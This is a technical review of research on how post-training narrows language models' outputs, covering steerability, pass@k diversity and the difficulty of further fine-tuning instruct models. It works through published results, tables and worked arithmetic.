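Dierking and colleagues tested this with models they had trained to favour one side of questions about cultural values. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model nearly always takes one side when the prompt doesn't specify one, from a loss of steerability, in which it fails to take the other side even when told to. An assistant that suggests meat dishes until it learns the user is vegan has a narrow default but is still steerable.

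### Asking for another view

The questions are everyday dilemmas, such as whether to fix a travel itinerary in advance or leave it open, and cover six dimensions of cultural difference. For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve runs per setup. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO to GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF to Llama 3.1. More than half of the test questions were about work and family, two topics absent from training.

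In the steerability test, the model was told to answer each question by a principle describing one side, then by a principle describing the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1.

| Stage | Takes the trained side by default | Follows both instructions | Recognises both sides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
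| After SFT towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After extra training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of the roughly 1,400 updates. When the model failed, it chose the trained side regardless of which side it was prompted to choose.

The loss was much smaller when the models wrote their own answers. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant fully taking the requested side and 4 meant neutral. For requests that went against the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The models still tended to argue for the requested side in prose, even though they almost never picked it from a list. The training used only multiple-choice questions, so part of the collapse is probably specific to that format.

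The DPO runs show that a model's default can narrow without a large loss of steerability. GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side almost every time at every penalty weight (β) tested. It followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions with β at 2, but on fewer than 25% with β at 0.05.

The RLHF results are less consistent. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster under a weaker penalty, and the trained side was the default on 92% of questions at β = 0.001 and 52% at β = 0.2. But in free text, models trained with a stronger penalty were often less steerable, scoring 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001. The penalty in these runs depended only on the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so both could become unlikely without being penalised. At β = 0.1, the finished models gave the two answer letters only 13% of the probability, and the judge rejected 31% of their free-text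 answers as malformed. Standard RLHF penalises changes to every token, so these runs are weak evidence of how its penalty affects steerability.

Some disagreement among raters did not prevent the collapse. When Dierking and colleagues reversed the preference on a quarter of the training questions, the reward model still scored the majority side higher on most questions, and the default was as narrow as with unanimous raters. With 45% reversed, the model took the trained side 70% of the time under the weakest penalty.

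A model that ignores a request may be unable to tell which answer fits the request, or may be able to tell and still choose the other. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues gave models the same description of a side but asked only which answer expressed it. The models also failed this recognition test on most of the questions where steering failed. The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone. Steerability returned to 95% after a small number of updates, while the default mostly stayed on the trained side.

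The fast recovery suggests that the earlier training suppressed the models' knowledge of the other side without erasing it. It doesn't prove that lost recognition made the models less steerable, because the two kinds of prompt have similar wording and a model with a strong bias toward one option would fail both tests. The repair also had side effects. After it, one of the twelve models gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time.

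The training signal was deliberately one-sided, which makes the cause clear but the experiment unlike the training of deployed models. Companies combine many objectives and train models to follow instructions, which may protect steerability. Each setup had only one run per side of each dimension, so it's unclear how much chance affected the results.

### Searching by repeated sampling

Sampling many answers is another way to get better results from a model without training it. A user can take the most common final answer, which is called majority voting. If a program can check the answers, only one needs to be correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. Both methods depend on the attempts being different.

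If a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly and its attempts are independent, a majority of eleven attempts is right 75% of the time, and at least one of five attempts is right (pass@5) 99% of the time. If the model instead repeats one answer to each question, and that answer is right for 60% of the questions, majority voting and pass@k both stay at 60%, however many samples the user draws.

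Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, express this difference as a variance. For two attempts,

pass@2 = 1 − [(average error rate)² + variance of the error rate across questions].

Two models can have the same average error rate of 0.4 but differ in pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts is correct. If every question is equally hard for the model, the error rate has zero variance across questions and pass@2 is 84%. If the model always gives the same answer to a given question, the variance is 0.24 and pass@2 is 60%.

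Dang and colleagues saw this variance grow during SFT on maths problems, which explains the fall in pass@k they reported in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*. In two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, more and more problems had a success rate close to 0 or 1, and the models settled on a single line of reasoning for each. The effect was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a broader reasoning dataset, where pass@32 kept rising but more slowly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent collapse in models trained with reinforcement learning, but tested only up to ten attempts per problem.

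Losses from reinforcement learning often appear only when models get many attempts at each problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

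Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a single training run. These are its scores on unseen competition problems.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions that the base model could already reach, but makes some of those solutions unreachable in practice. Their results include exceptions, such as MATH500, an easier test on which models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared scored slightly above the base model when given 256 attempts per problem.

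One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct, and reports that RLVR models then do better than base models at every k. But guessing can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues found the same trend in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. They also read each model's reasoning on the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

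Much of the loss may come from training for too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7B maths model for 20 passes over the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. The total can therefore fall even when a model gains new abilities. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

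The most careful check, Yang's *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026), retested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. At the usual limits on answer length, none showed a statistically reliable crossover after correction for multiple tests. The length limit can also distort the comparison, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of space on 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version.

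Yang tested models on 1,060 new problems with a 32,000-token limit and found reliable crossovers in two 1.5B models but not in two 7B models. The 1.5B models gained 8 and 11 percentage points on the first attempt but lost about 2 points at 128 attempts. The loss came from 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve, on which the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second.

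Such a loss barely changes the average success rate over all attempts. If a problem's success rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, pass@1 for that problem drops by less than a percentage point, but the chance of solving it within 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%.

Some models therefore do lose performance at large k, but the loss is usually small, and reinforcement learning does not always cause it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that training mainly sharpens abilities the base model already has but may add new ones near the limit of what that model can do. None of these experiments tested RLHF. The closest evidence on preference training comes from Shypula and colleagues, who found that it increased the number of distinct working programs.

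### Opinion polls and simulated populations

In a simulated opinion poll, each simulated person's answer has to be plausible, and the proportions of answers have to match the population. If 60% of a population supports a policy and the model always gives the majority view, the simulated poll shows 100% support.

Steerability can fix this in principle. Suppose a population is split evenly between two parties, and 90% of one and 30% of the other support the policy. A researcher could prompt the model to answer as members of each party and combine the results, which would give the correct 60%. But if the model gives only each party's majority view, the combined result would be 50%, with no disagreement within either party. That total is only 10 points off, but the results would be useless for studying dissent within parties.

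Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this problem in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared models' answers to US opinion-poll questions with those of different demographic groups. The models represented many groups poorly, and telling a model to answer as a member of a given group did not remove the mismatch. The tested models are now old, and comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of preference training.

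Dierking and colleagues repeated their SFT experiment with questions from the same series of Pew surveys. They chose 719 political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposite majorities, each above 65%, and trained models to answer like one group or the other. Before training, Llama 3.1 already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the test questions, and followed instructions to answer as each group on 46%. After training, the models' default answers matched the favoured group's on 93% of questions, and they followed the instructions on 31%.

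Recognition rose from 13% to 33% in the same runs, even as steerability fell. This weakens the idea that models stop following a request because they can no longer recognise what it calls for. Training on recognition questions still raised steerability to 66%, well above its starting level. The test also checks only whether the model picks a group's majority answer, so a model could get a perfect score and still treat every group as unanimous.

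According to Dierking and colleagues, *Spectrum Tuning* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) found that released instruct models are less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. Murthy and colleagues similarly found that preference-trained models generally show less variety across simulated people. Researchers simulating a population may therefore do better with a base model, although it will also produce more nonsensical answers.

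### Learning from examples in the prompt

Users can also adapt a model by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot learning. The model can pick up the format, method or point of view from the examples without any change to its weights. If preference training weakened this ability, instruct models should gain less from examples than base models do.

In the available evidence on maths, worked examples helped an instruction-tuned model far more than its base version. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave 16 models up to 20 attempts at each problem. On GSM8K, eight worked examples raised the instruct version of Llama 3 70B from about 58% to 92%, still slightly below the base version, which rose from 91% to 95%.

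These numbers don't establish that instruct models are better at learning from examples. The base model was already close to the maximum score, so it had little room to improve. Munjal and colleagues also sampled the two groups differently, making each of a base model's attempts begin with a different token but using ordinary random sampling for the instruct models. If an instruct model's 20 attempts were much alike, that could explain part of its low score when given no examples. The scores were also sensitive to the choice of answer checker. On another maths test, switching checkers reduced the gap between the two versions of Qwen3-14B from 10.8 points to 0.8.

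Examples of a person's opinions may affect a model differently from examples of a method. Some of Sorensen and colleagues' tests ask a model to imitate an individual based on a few of that person's answers. To do this, the model must depart from its own default, which it doesn't need to do to solve a maths problem. A lower score on these tests could therefore reflect a strong default as much as a weaker ability to learn from examples.

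A related problem arises when the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised. Dierking and colleagues cite work by Sachin Goyal and colleagues, who found that models then rely on the prompt more at first, but less as instruction tuning continues. If a prompt says that a company has a new chief executive, for example, a model late in this training might still name the old one. The existing studies suggest that examples and facts in a prompt are less effective when they conflict with a trained default, but they don't show a general loss of few-shot learning.

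### Why a higher temperature does not restore the lost answers

Raising the temperature is the obvious way to get more varied answers. It brings all the probabilities closer together and keeps their order, so rare answers become more likely whether they are good or bad.

Suppose a model originally solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and spreads the other 50% evenly over 50 wrong answers. Training raises A to 98%, cuts B to 0.1%, and leaves 1.9% for the wrong answers. The table shows what happens when the user then doubles the temperature.

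| | Method A | Method B | All wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| After training, temperature 1 | 98% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| After training, temperature 2 | 50% | 1.6% | 49% |

The errors are almost back to their original level, but method B is still far below its original 20%. Any temperature that restores the ratio between A and B also changes all the other ratios.

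Temperature acts on each token, so small risks also add up over a long answer. If a higher temperature gives each token a 1% chance of starting an error that the model can't recover from, only about 13% of 200-token answers will avoid such an error. This is consistent with text-davinci-002 breaking down into nonsense in Janus's test.

Yue and colleagues tested the idea by raising the temperature of an RLVR model until its entropy matched that of its base model. On one set of competition problems, this meant going from 0.6 to 0.9, which roughly doubled the entropy. The model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The two models' probabilities were now equally spread out, but over different sets of answers.

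Dang and colleagues found a similar trade-off after SFT. Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 made success rates less extreme across problems but lowered average accuracy. Methods that cut off unlikely tokens didn't solve the problem either. The best of them reached a pass@4 of 67% with Gemma 2 2B on GSM8K, while they estimated that trying each of the model's four most probable final answers once would have reached 83%. Ordinary sampling therefore missed many correct answers to which the model still gave some probability, because most attempts repeated the most probable answers.

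## Do instruct models gain less from further fine-tuning than base models?

OpenAI first let a few developers fine-tune GPT-4 in November 2023. Its announcement, *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), reported preliminary results in which GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning brought meaningful improvements. A later help page, *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning*, repeats the warning. Both pages use "base model" for GPT-4 as released, which had already been through RLHF. GPT-3.5 Turbo had too, so the difference between the two models is little evidence about the effect of RLHF.

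Supersimple, a data analysis company and early OpenAI customer, saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned several OpenAI models to turn users' questions into its own query language and tested them on 100 questions. The Decoder's *Supersimple fine-tunes GPT-4 and sees diminishing returns in performance leaps* reports that fine-tuning helped the GPT-3 base model Davinci most, GPT-3.5 less and GPT-4 least, though the fine-tuned GPT-4 still performed best. Each step goes to a stronger model, but only the step from Davinci to GPT-3.5 also goes from a base model to a post-trained one.

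Other customers got large improvements from GPT-4 with more effort. In OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), the Korean telephone company SK Telecom reports 33% better recognition of what callers want after several weeks of joint work. Harvey, which makes legal software, had tried ordinary fine-tuning and wanted a larger improvement. OpenAI changed every stage of training for it and added case law equivalent to 10 billion tokens. Lawyers then preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. These figures come from the company selling the service, but they suggest that a model can be hard to improve with a small dataset and still improve with a large one. OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service since May 2026.

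### A stronger model has less to gain

Suppose fine-tuning halves any model's errors. A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 75%, and one that starts at 80% rises to 90%. The second gains less than half as many percentage points, although fine-tuning worked equally well on both.

This effect is easy to see in *LoRA Land*, for which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten small models on each of 31 tasks, such as classifying support calls and writing database queries. They used LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Four of the models came in both a base and an instruct version. The table shows their average scores out of 100.

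| Model | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2B | 14.5 | 65.7 | 32.6 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 18.7 | 64.5 | 37.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.2 | 69.6 | 37.0 | 70.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.1 | 73.2 | 46.2 | 72.4 |
| Average | 21.4 | 68.3 | 38.4 | 68.3 |

The base models gained 47 points on average and the instruct models gained 30, but their final scores were level. Much of the base models' gain probably came from learning to answer at all, because before fine-tuning they often produced long, irrelevant text.

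Zephyr 7B, a relative of Mistral that Hugging Face had trained with DPO, had the highest average after fine-tuning, 74.2. So preference training did not prevent this model from adapting well. But the experiment covers small models from 2023 and early 2024, and Zhao and colleagues used one learning rate for all of them. Most of the tasks were also narrow and came with thousands of examples, so a model that learned slowly at first could still catch up.

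### Training the base model instead

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, make the most direct case that instruct models are hard to fine-tune. They report that training an instruct model directly often improves it only slightly and sometimes makes it worse. Their alternative is to train the paired base model and add the resulting change in weights to the instruct model:

new instruct weights = instruct weights + (tuned base weights − base weights).

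If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.51 in the instruct model, and fine-tuning moves the base model's weight to 0.53, the new instruct weight is 0.54.

This can only work if the two models are similar enough for a change calculated in one to make sense in the other. To check, Wu and colleagues calculated

σ = Σ|W_base − W_instruct| / (Σ|W_base| + Σ|W_instruct|),

which is 0 for identical weights and approaches 1 when one set is far larger than the other. The average was 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B and below 0.05 for every pair they measured. Since the denominator adds up both models, 0.016 means that weights differ by about 3% of their typical size. That 3% is also everything that separates an assistant from a text predictor, so a low σ alone doesn't show that the transfer will work.

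For their main test, Wu and colleagues picked 2,000 highly rated examples from a general instruction dataset. They trained each model on these examples, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, and tested both versions on 19 benchmarks for maths, code, and knowledge and reasoning. The table shows averages over the three subject areas and both kinds of training.

| Instruct model | Before | Trained directly | Change transferred from base |
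|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

Direct training hurt all three Qwen3 models and barely helped three of the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods performed almost equally well, with direct training slightly ahead when all the weights were updated.

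Wu and colleagues also tested six models from the Falcon, Gemma and Yi families, with more mixed results. Direct training lowered Gemma 3 4B's score by almost 7 points but raised Falcon3 10B's by 3. Over all 13 models, direct training raised the average by more than a point on four, lowered it by more than a point on five, and made little difference to the other four. The transferred change did better than direct training on every model except Falcon3 10B and Yi 6B. That is a good record, though Wu and colleagues overstate it when they call the advantage consistent. The results are weaker evidence that instruct models in general resist fine-tuning, since direct training improved several of them.

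### Failing to learn or forgetting

An average over 19 benchmarks can't show why a score fell. Suppose fine-tuning raises scores by 3 points each on three benchmarks related to the training data and lowers them by 1 point each on the other sixteen. The average drops by about 0.4 points, and a reader might conclude that the model learned nothing.

The largest fall in the main table, 4.0 points for Qwen3 4B with LoRA, looks more like damage than a failure to learn. Updating all of the model's weights lowered its score by only 0.6 points. More than half of the LoRA drop was in coding, and most of that came from LiveCodeBench, where the score fell from 50.1 to 33.3. On one of that benchmark's three parts, it fell from 41.8 to 13.1, whereas a model that had only failed to learn from 2,000 examples would have stayed near 41.8.

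Training and testing on the same subject measures learning more fairly. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on one code dataset and two maths datasets.

| Model and training data | Tested on | Before | Trained directly | Transferred |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 8B, Code-Z1 | Code | 72.7 | 67.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, LIMO | Maths | 74.5 | 72.6 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, OpenR1-Math | Maths | 74.5 | 72.1 | 75.7 |
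| Llama 3.1 8B, Code-Z1 | Code | 50.9 | 41.5 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LIMO | Maths | 56.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenR1-Math | Maths | 56.8 | 54.6 | 58.0 |

In all six cases, direct training lowered the score in the subject it was meant to teach. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because forgetting unrelated skills can't explain it. But the transferred changes added only 0.6 to 1.2 points where they helped, and with LIMO they made Llama worse at maths. Neither version learned much from the datasets, so the methods differed mainly in how much harm they did.

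In a medical test, Wu and colleagues also report how well the base model itself learned. They trained the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 medical examples. The instruct model's score fell from 32.2 to 31.4, while the base model's rose only from 29.5 to 30.1. The base model's own scores therefore don't show that it was a much better learner, and it still finished behind the trained instruct model. Yet adding the change from the base model's training to the original instruct model raised the instruct model's score to 34.9, a gain about five times as large as the base model's own. The instruct model thus benefited more from the transferred change than from the change it learned itself.

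Wu and colleagues looked for the reason in the training curves of Qwen3 8B. At the first step, the instruct model's loss on the new examples was 22.6% higher than the base model's, and its gradient, which sets the direction and strength of each update, was 3.25 times as large. The instruct model's gradient then shrank very quickly, while the base model's fell more gradually, by 58%. By the last of the 61 steps, the gradients were about equal, but the instruct model's loss was still 2.4% higher. Wu and colleagues interpret this as resistance from the instruction-following training, after which the model settles into a rigid state.

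The same numbers can also be read more favourably. The gap shrank from 22.6% to 2.4%, so the instruct model reduced its loss by more than the base model did. If the base model's loss fell by 10%, for example, the instruct model's fell by about 25%. This does not look much like resistance to fine-tuning, though it fits the idea that a model can learn to imitate new examples and get worse at solving problems as a result.

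Wu and colleagues' last experiment shows that instruct models can gain a lot from further fine-tuning when they have a lot to learn and the data teaches it. They trained vision-language models on 10,000 questions about charts, then tested them on similar questions. Direct training raised the 11B version of Llama 3.2 Vision from 22.1 to 74.4, slightly above the 74.1 it reached with the transferred change. Gemma 3 27B went from 41.9 to 60.3 with direct training and to 63.8 with the transferred change.

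### Two independent tests

Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, found even larger losses from direct training. They trained four instruct models on 2,000 worked maths solutions and measured their average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Instruct model | Before | Trained directly | Change transferred from base | GIFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
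| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |

Direct training roughly halved the maths accuracy of three models. This took about eight updates, with one pass over 2,000 examples in batches of 256, so the models were very easy to change.

The transferred change was also less reliable in Ruan and colleagues' tests, where it lowered Qwen2.5's score at all six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The 32B model's score fell by 2.4 points, whereas Wu and colleagues had found a gain of 0.5 with different data and benchmarks. Training on the base model and transferring the change can therefore still lower scores.

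Ruan and colleagues' method, GIFT, also trains the base model and transfers the change, but it weights each token of the example solutions by the probability that the instruct model assigns to it. A token with a probability of 90% counts ninety times as much as one with 1%, so the base model learns mainly from the parts of a solution that were already likely under the instruct model. With GIFT, Qwen2.5 7B gained 1.6 points rather than losing 3.3. Weighting by the base model's probabilities instead gave about the same result as no training. GIFT's improvement suggests that tokens with a low probability under the instruct model cause much of the harm, either because they are mistakes or because they belong to a different style.

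Their medical test separates learning from forgetting more clearly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tested it on that set and two others. Direct training raised the MedMCQA score slightly, from 57.4 to 57.9, but lowered the other two by 5 and 11 points. The transferred change lowered the MedMCQA score to 55.9 but added 10 points on one of the other sets. The transfer raised the average score and direct training lowered it, though direct training did better on the questions most like the training data.

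Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, tested both methods by adapting Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about Portuguese reports from oil-well drilling. They first continued pretraining on the raw text of about 17,000 reports, using either the instruct model directly or the base model with a transfer afterwards. The transfer gave better answers at all five checkpoints for both models. At full strength, the instruct models trained directly on raw text gave worse answers at every checkpoint than the same models without this training.

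But Guerra and colleagues also trained the instruct models directly on questions and answers, and that worked well. Qwen's score, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to a reference answer's, rose from roughly 69% to 74.7% with only about 320 training examples. That was more than either the base or the instruct version had gained from the raw reports. The instruct models had responded badly to those reports, which contain no questions or replies, so training on them could easily weaken the habit of answering. Guerra and colleagues did not train the base models on questions and answers, so we don't know whether those would have gained more.

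### Instruct models that learned as well or faster

When the Intern-S1 team at Shanghai AI Laboratory built a scientific model on top of Alibaba's Qwen3, it had to choose between starting from a base or an instruct version. In a trial, the team fine-tuned base and instruct versions of a small model, both with and without continued pretraining first. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports that the instruct version finished ahead on coding and about level elsewhere. The team's explanation is that the original post-training had taught new coding skills but in other subjects had mostly brought out abilities the base model already had.

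The team also worried that an instruct model's narrower outputs would hold back later reinforcement learning. On a set of maths prompts, entropy was 0.19 for a base model after fine-tuning and 0.15 for an instruct model after continued pretraining and fine-tuning. If these are the usual averages per token, they correspond to about 1.21 and 1.16 plausible next tokens at each step. The team judged from experience that adjusting the reinforcement learning settings could make up for such a gap, but reported no test of this. Only the instruct model had been through continued pretraining, which could have raised or lowered its entropy, so the comparison is uneven.

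In an older study, *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023) found that an instruction-tuned model needed less data to learn new tasks. They compared Google's T5-3B with Tk-Instruct, a version of it fine-tuned on 757 tasks with written instructions. They trained both on 119 new tasks and scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. T5 scored 71.0 when trained on all the available data. When Tk-Instruct learned all the tasks together, it scored 70.4 with 6% of the data and 73.1 with 25%.

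Part of this advantage comes from Tk-Instruct learning the tasks together, while T5 learned them one at a time. When Tk-Instruct also learned each task separately, it scored 68.3 with 6% of the data, 71.7 with 25% and 72.0 with all of it. It still matched T5's final score with about a quarter of the data, but its own final score was only about one point higher, so instruction tuning improved data efficiency more than final performance.

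Familiarity with similar tasks doesn't explain all of the remaining difference. Gupta and colleagues trained another copy of T5 on the same 757 tasks without instructions, and with 6% of the new data it reached only 64.3. However, Tk-Instruct's prompts included a description of each task and two solved examples, while T5's contained only the input, so better prompts may explain some of Tk-Instruct's apparently faster learning. Tk-Instruct had also received only supervised training, so this result applies to instruction tuning and doesn't show the effect of preference training.

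### Data, format and learning rate

If a model's own answers are better than the training examples, learning from the examples will lower its score. Suppose an instruct model solves 70% of a set of problems, and a model that imitated the examples perfectly would solve 60%. Successful training moves the instruct model down towards 60%, while a base model that starts at 30% improves on the same data. The result would match what people describe as resistance, even though the instruct model had learned to imitate the examples.

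That explanation fits Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 especially well. Their developers had already trained them extensively on maths, so they may have had little to learn from another 2,000 solutions from elsewhere. It also fits the success of GIFT's weighting. To test it, researchers could train each model on correct answers it wrote itself, or on answers from a much stronger model, and see whether performance still drops. The explanation accounts less well for the transferred changes, which came from the same examples but usually did less harm. This may be because a base model, whose loss on the examples starts lower, needs a smaller change to fit them.

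The format of the training answers matters too. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B many attempts at each problem with its written reasoning switched on, the directly trained version scored more than 30% below the original, while the version with the transferred change did about as well as the original. If the training answers contained no such reasoning, direct training could have taught the model to skip it. The main comparison had reasoning switched off, so most of this loss didn't show up there. Wu and colleagues also cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, which could have removed the ends of long solutions.

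Sampling can exaggerate the damage from fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which they say amplifies the effect of shifts in an instruct model's distribution. If a short round of training spreads out the model's narrow distribution, it will make more random errors even if its most likely answer is still correct. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy might therefore fall by less than half. This is less of a concern for their medical results, which come from multiple-choice questions.

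A badly chosen learning rate could produce any of these losses. Ruan and colleagues used the same rate for every method, as did Wu and colleagues in their tests on code and maths data. A rate that suits a base model may be too high for an instruct model that needs only small corrections. Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.8 on Ruan and colleagues' maths benchmarks before training and just over half that afterwards, so even a learning rate of zero would have given a better result. The losses show that particular runs did harm, but not how much the models could have gained with better settings.

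Wu and colleagues checked whether the learning rate could explain the difference for one model, Llama 3.2 1B, by trying four learning rates at each of several LoRA sizes and keeping the best result. The transferred change still beat direct training at every size, and direct training got worse as the LoRA size increased. The learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference for that model. Nobody in these studies ran the same check on the larger Qwen models, which showed some of the biggest losses.

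### The missing comparison

Even if instruct models gain less, the cause could be their SFT rather than preference training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When RL Fails after SFT* that models with excessive SFT often improve little during later reinforcement learning, with no preference stage involved.

Narrow outputs may also be linked to poor adaptability. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes research linking low output diversity in overtrained SFT models to poor results from GRPO. It also cites evidence that a high score after SFT doesn't reliably predict a high score after reinforcement learning, and that pass@k with many attempts is a better predictor. Developers who choose the checkpoint with the best first answers may therefore choose one with less room to improve. These findings may not apply to further SFT, because it trains the model on answers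 supplied by someone else, while reinforcement learning depends on variety in the model's own attempts.

To isolate the effect of the preference stage, researchers would have to fine-tune a model's checkpoints from just before and just after that stage on the same new task. No such study seems to have been published. The closest evidence is Zephyr's high score in *LoRA Land*, but the models compared there also differed in their SFT data. The checkpoints needed for a proper test have been public for two years. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the recipe behind the models that West and Potts tested, lists them for every stage at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A small laboratory could run the experiment with the 8B versions. It would also need a control model that gets extra SFT instead of DPO, because otherwise the DPO model might do worse simply because it was trained for longer.

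## Why would a narrowed model learn more slowly?

There is a theoretical reason to expect a narrowed model to learn slowly from further reinforcement learning, which trains it only on its own answers. If the model has almost stopped giving the right answer, it has little chance to learn from it. In SFT, where the training data supplies the right answer, the same mathematics predicts larger updates.

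### Learning from the model's own answers

Suppose a model can give only two answers, A and B, and new training rewards A with 1 and B with 0. If p is the probability of A, the average push towards A is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is about 4% as strong when p is 1% as when p is 50%. Supervised fine-tuning on A gives a push proportional to 1 − p, which is about twice as strong when p is 1% (0.99) as when p is 50% (0.5).

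The table shows how long it takes to raise A to 50% with small updates. The units are arbitrary but the same in both columns.

| Starting probability of A | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |

Each tenfold drop in A's starting probability makes reinforcement learning take eight or nine times as long, but adds less than three units of training time to supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

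These figures apply to training that follows the exact average gradient, but in practice developers estimate the gradient from a few samples. With GRPO, they might sample eight answers and compare each one's score with the group's average. If the model gives B 99% of the time, about 92% of groups (0.99^8) contain only B. Every score in such a group equals the average, so the model learns nothing from it. At an even split between two answers, fewer than 1% of groups contain only one answer.

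GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges the updates from the few groups with mixed rewards. With groups of eight, this raises the average push at a 1% success rate from 4% to only about 6% of the push at a 50% success rate. Developers can discard groups whose rewards are all the same, but at a 1% success rate they would then have to sample about 13 groups for each one they keep.

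This argument depends on how much the rewards vary, not how much the answers vary. A model can write a hundred different proofs and learn nothing if all of them are wrong and score zero, yet it can get a strong signal from just two stock proofs if one is right. Narrow outputs therefore slow reinforcement learning only when the model's usual answers all earn about the same reward and better answers are rare.

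Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result. For any prompt,

size of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

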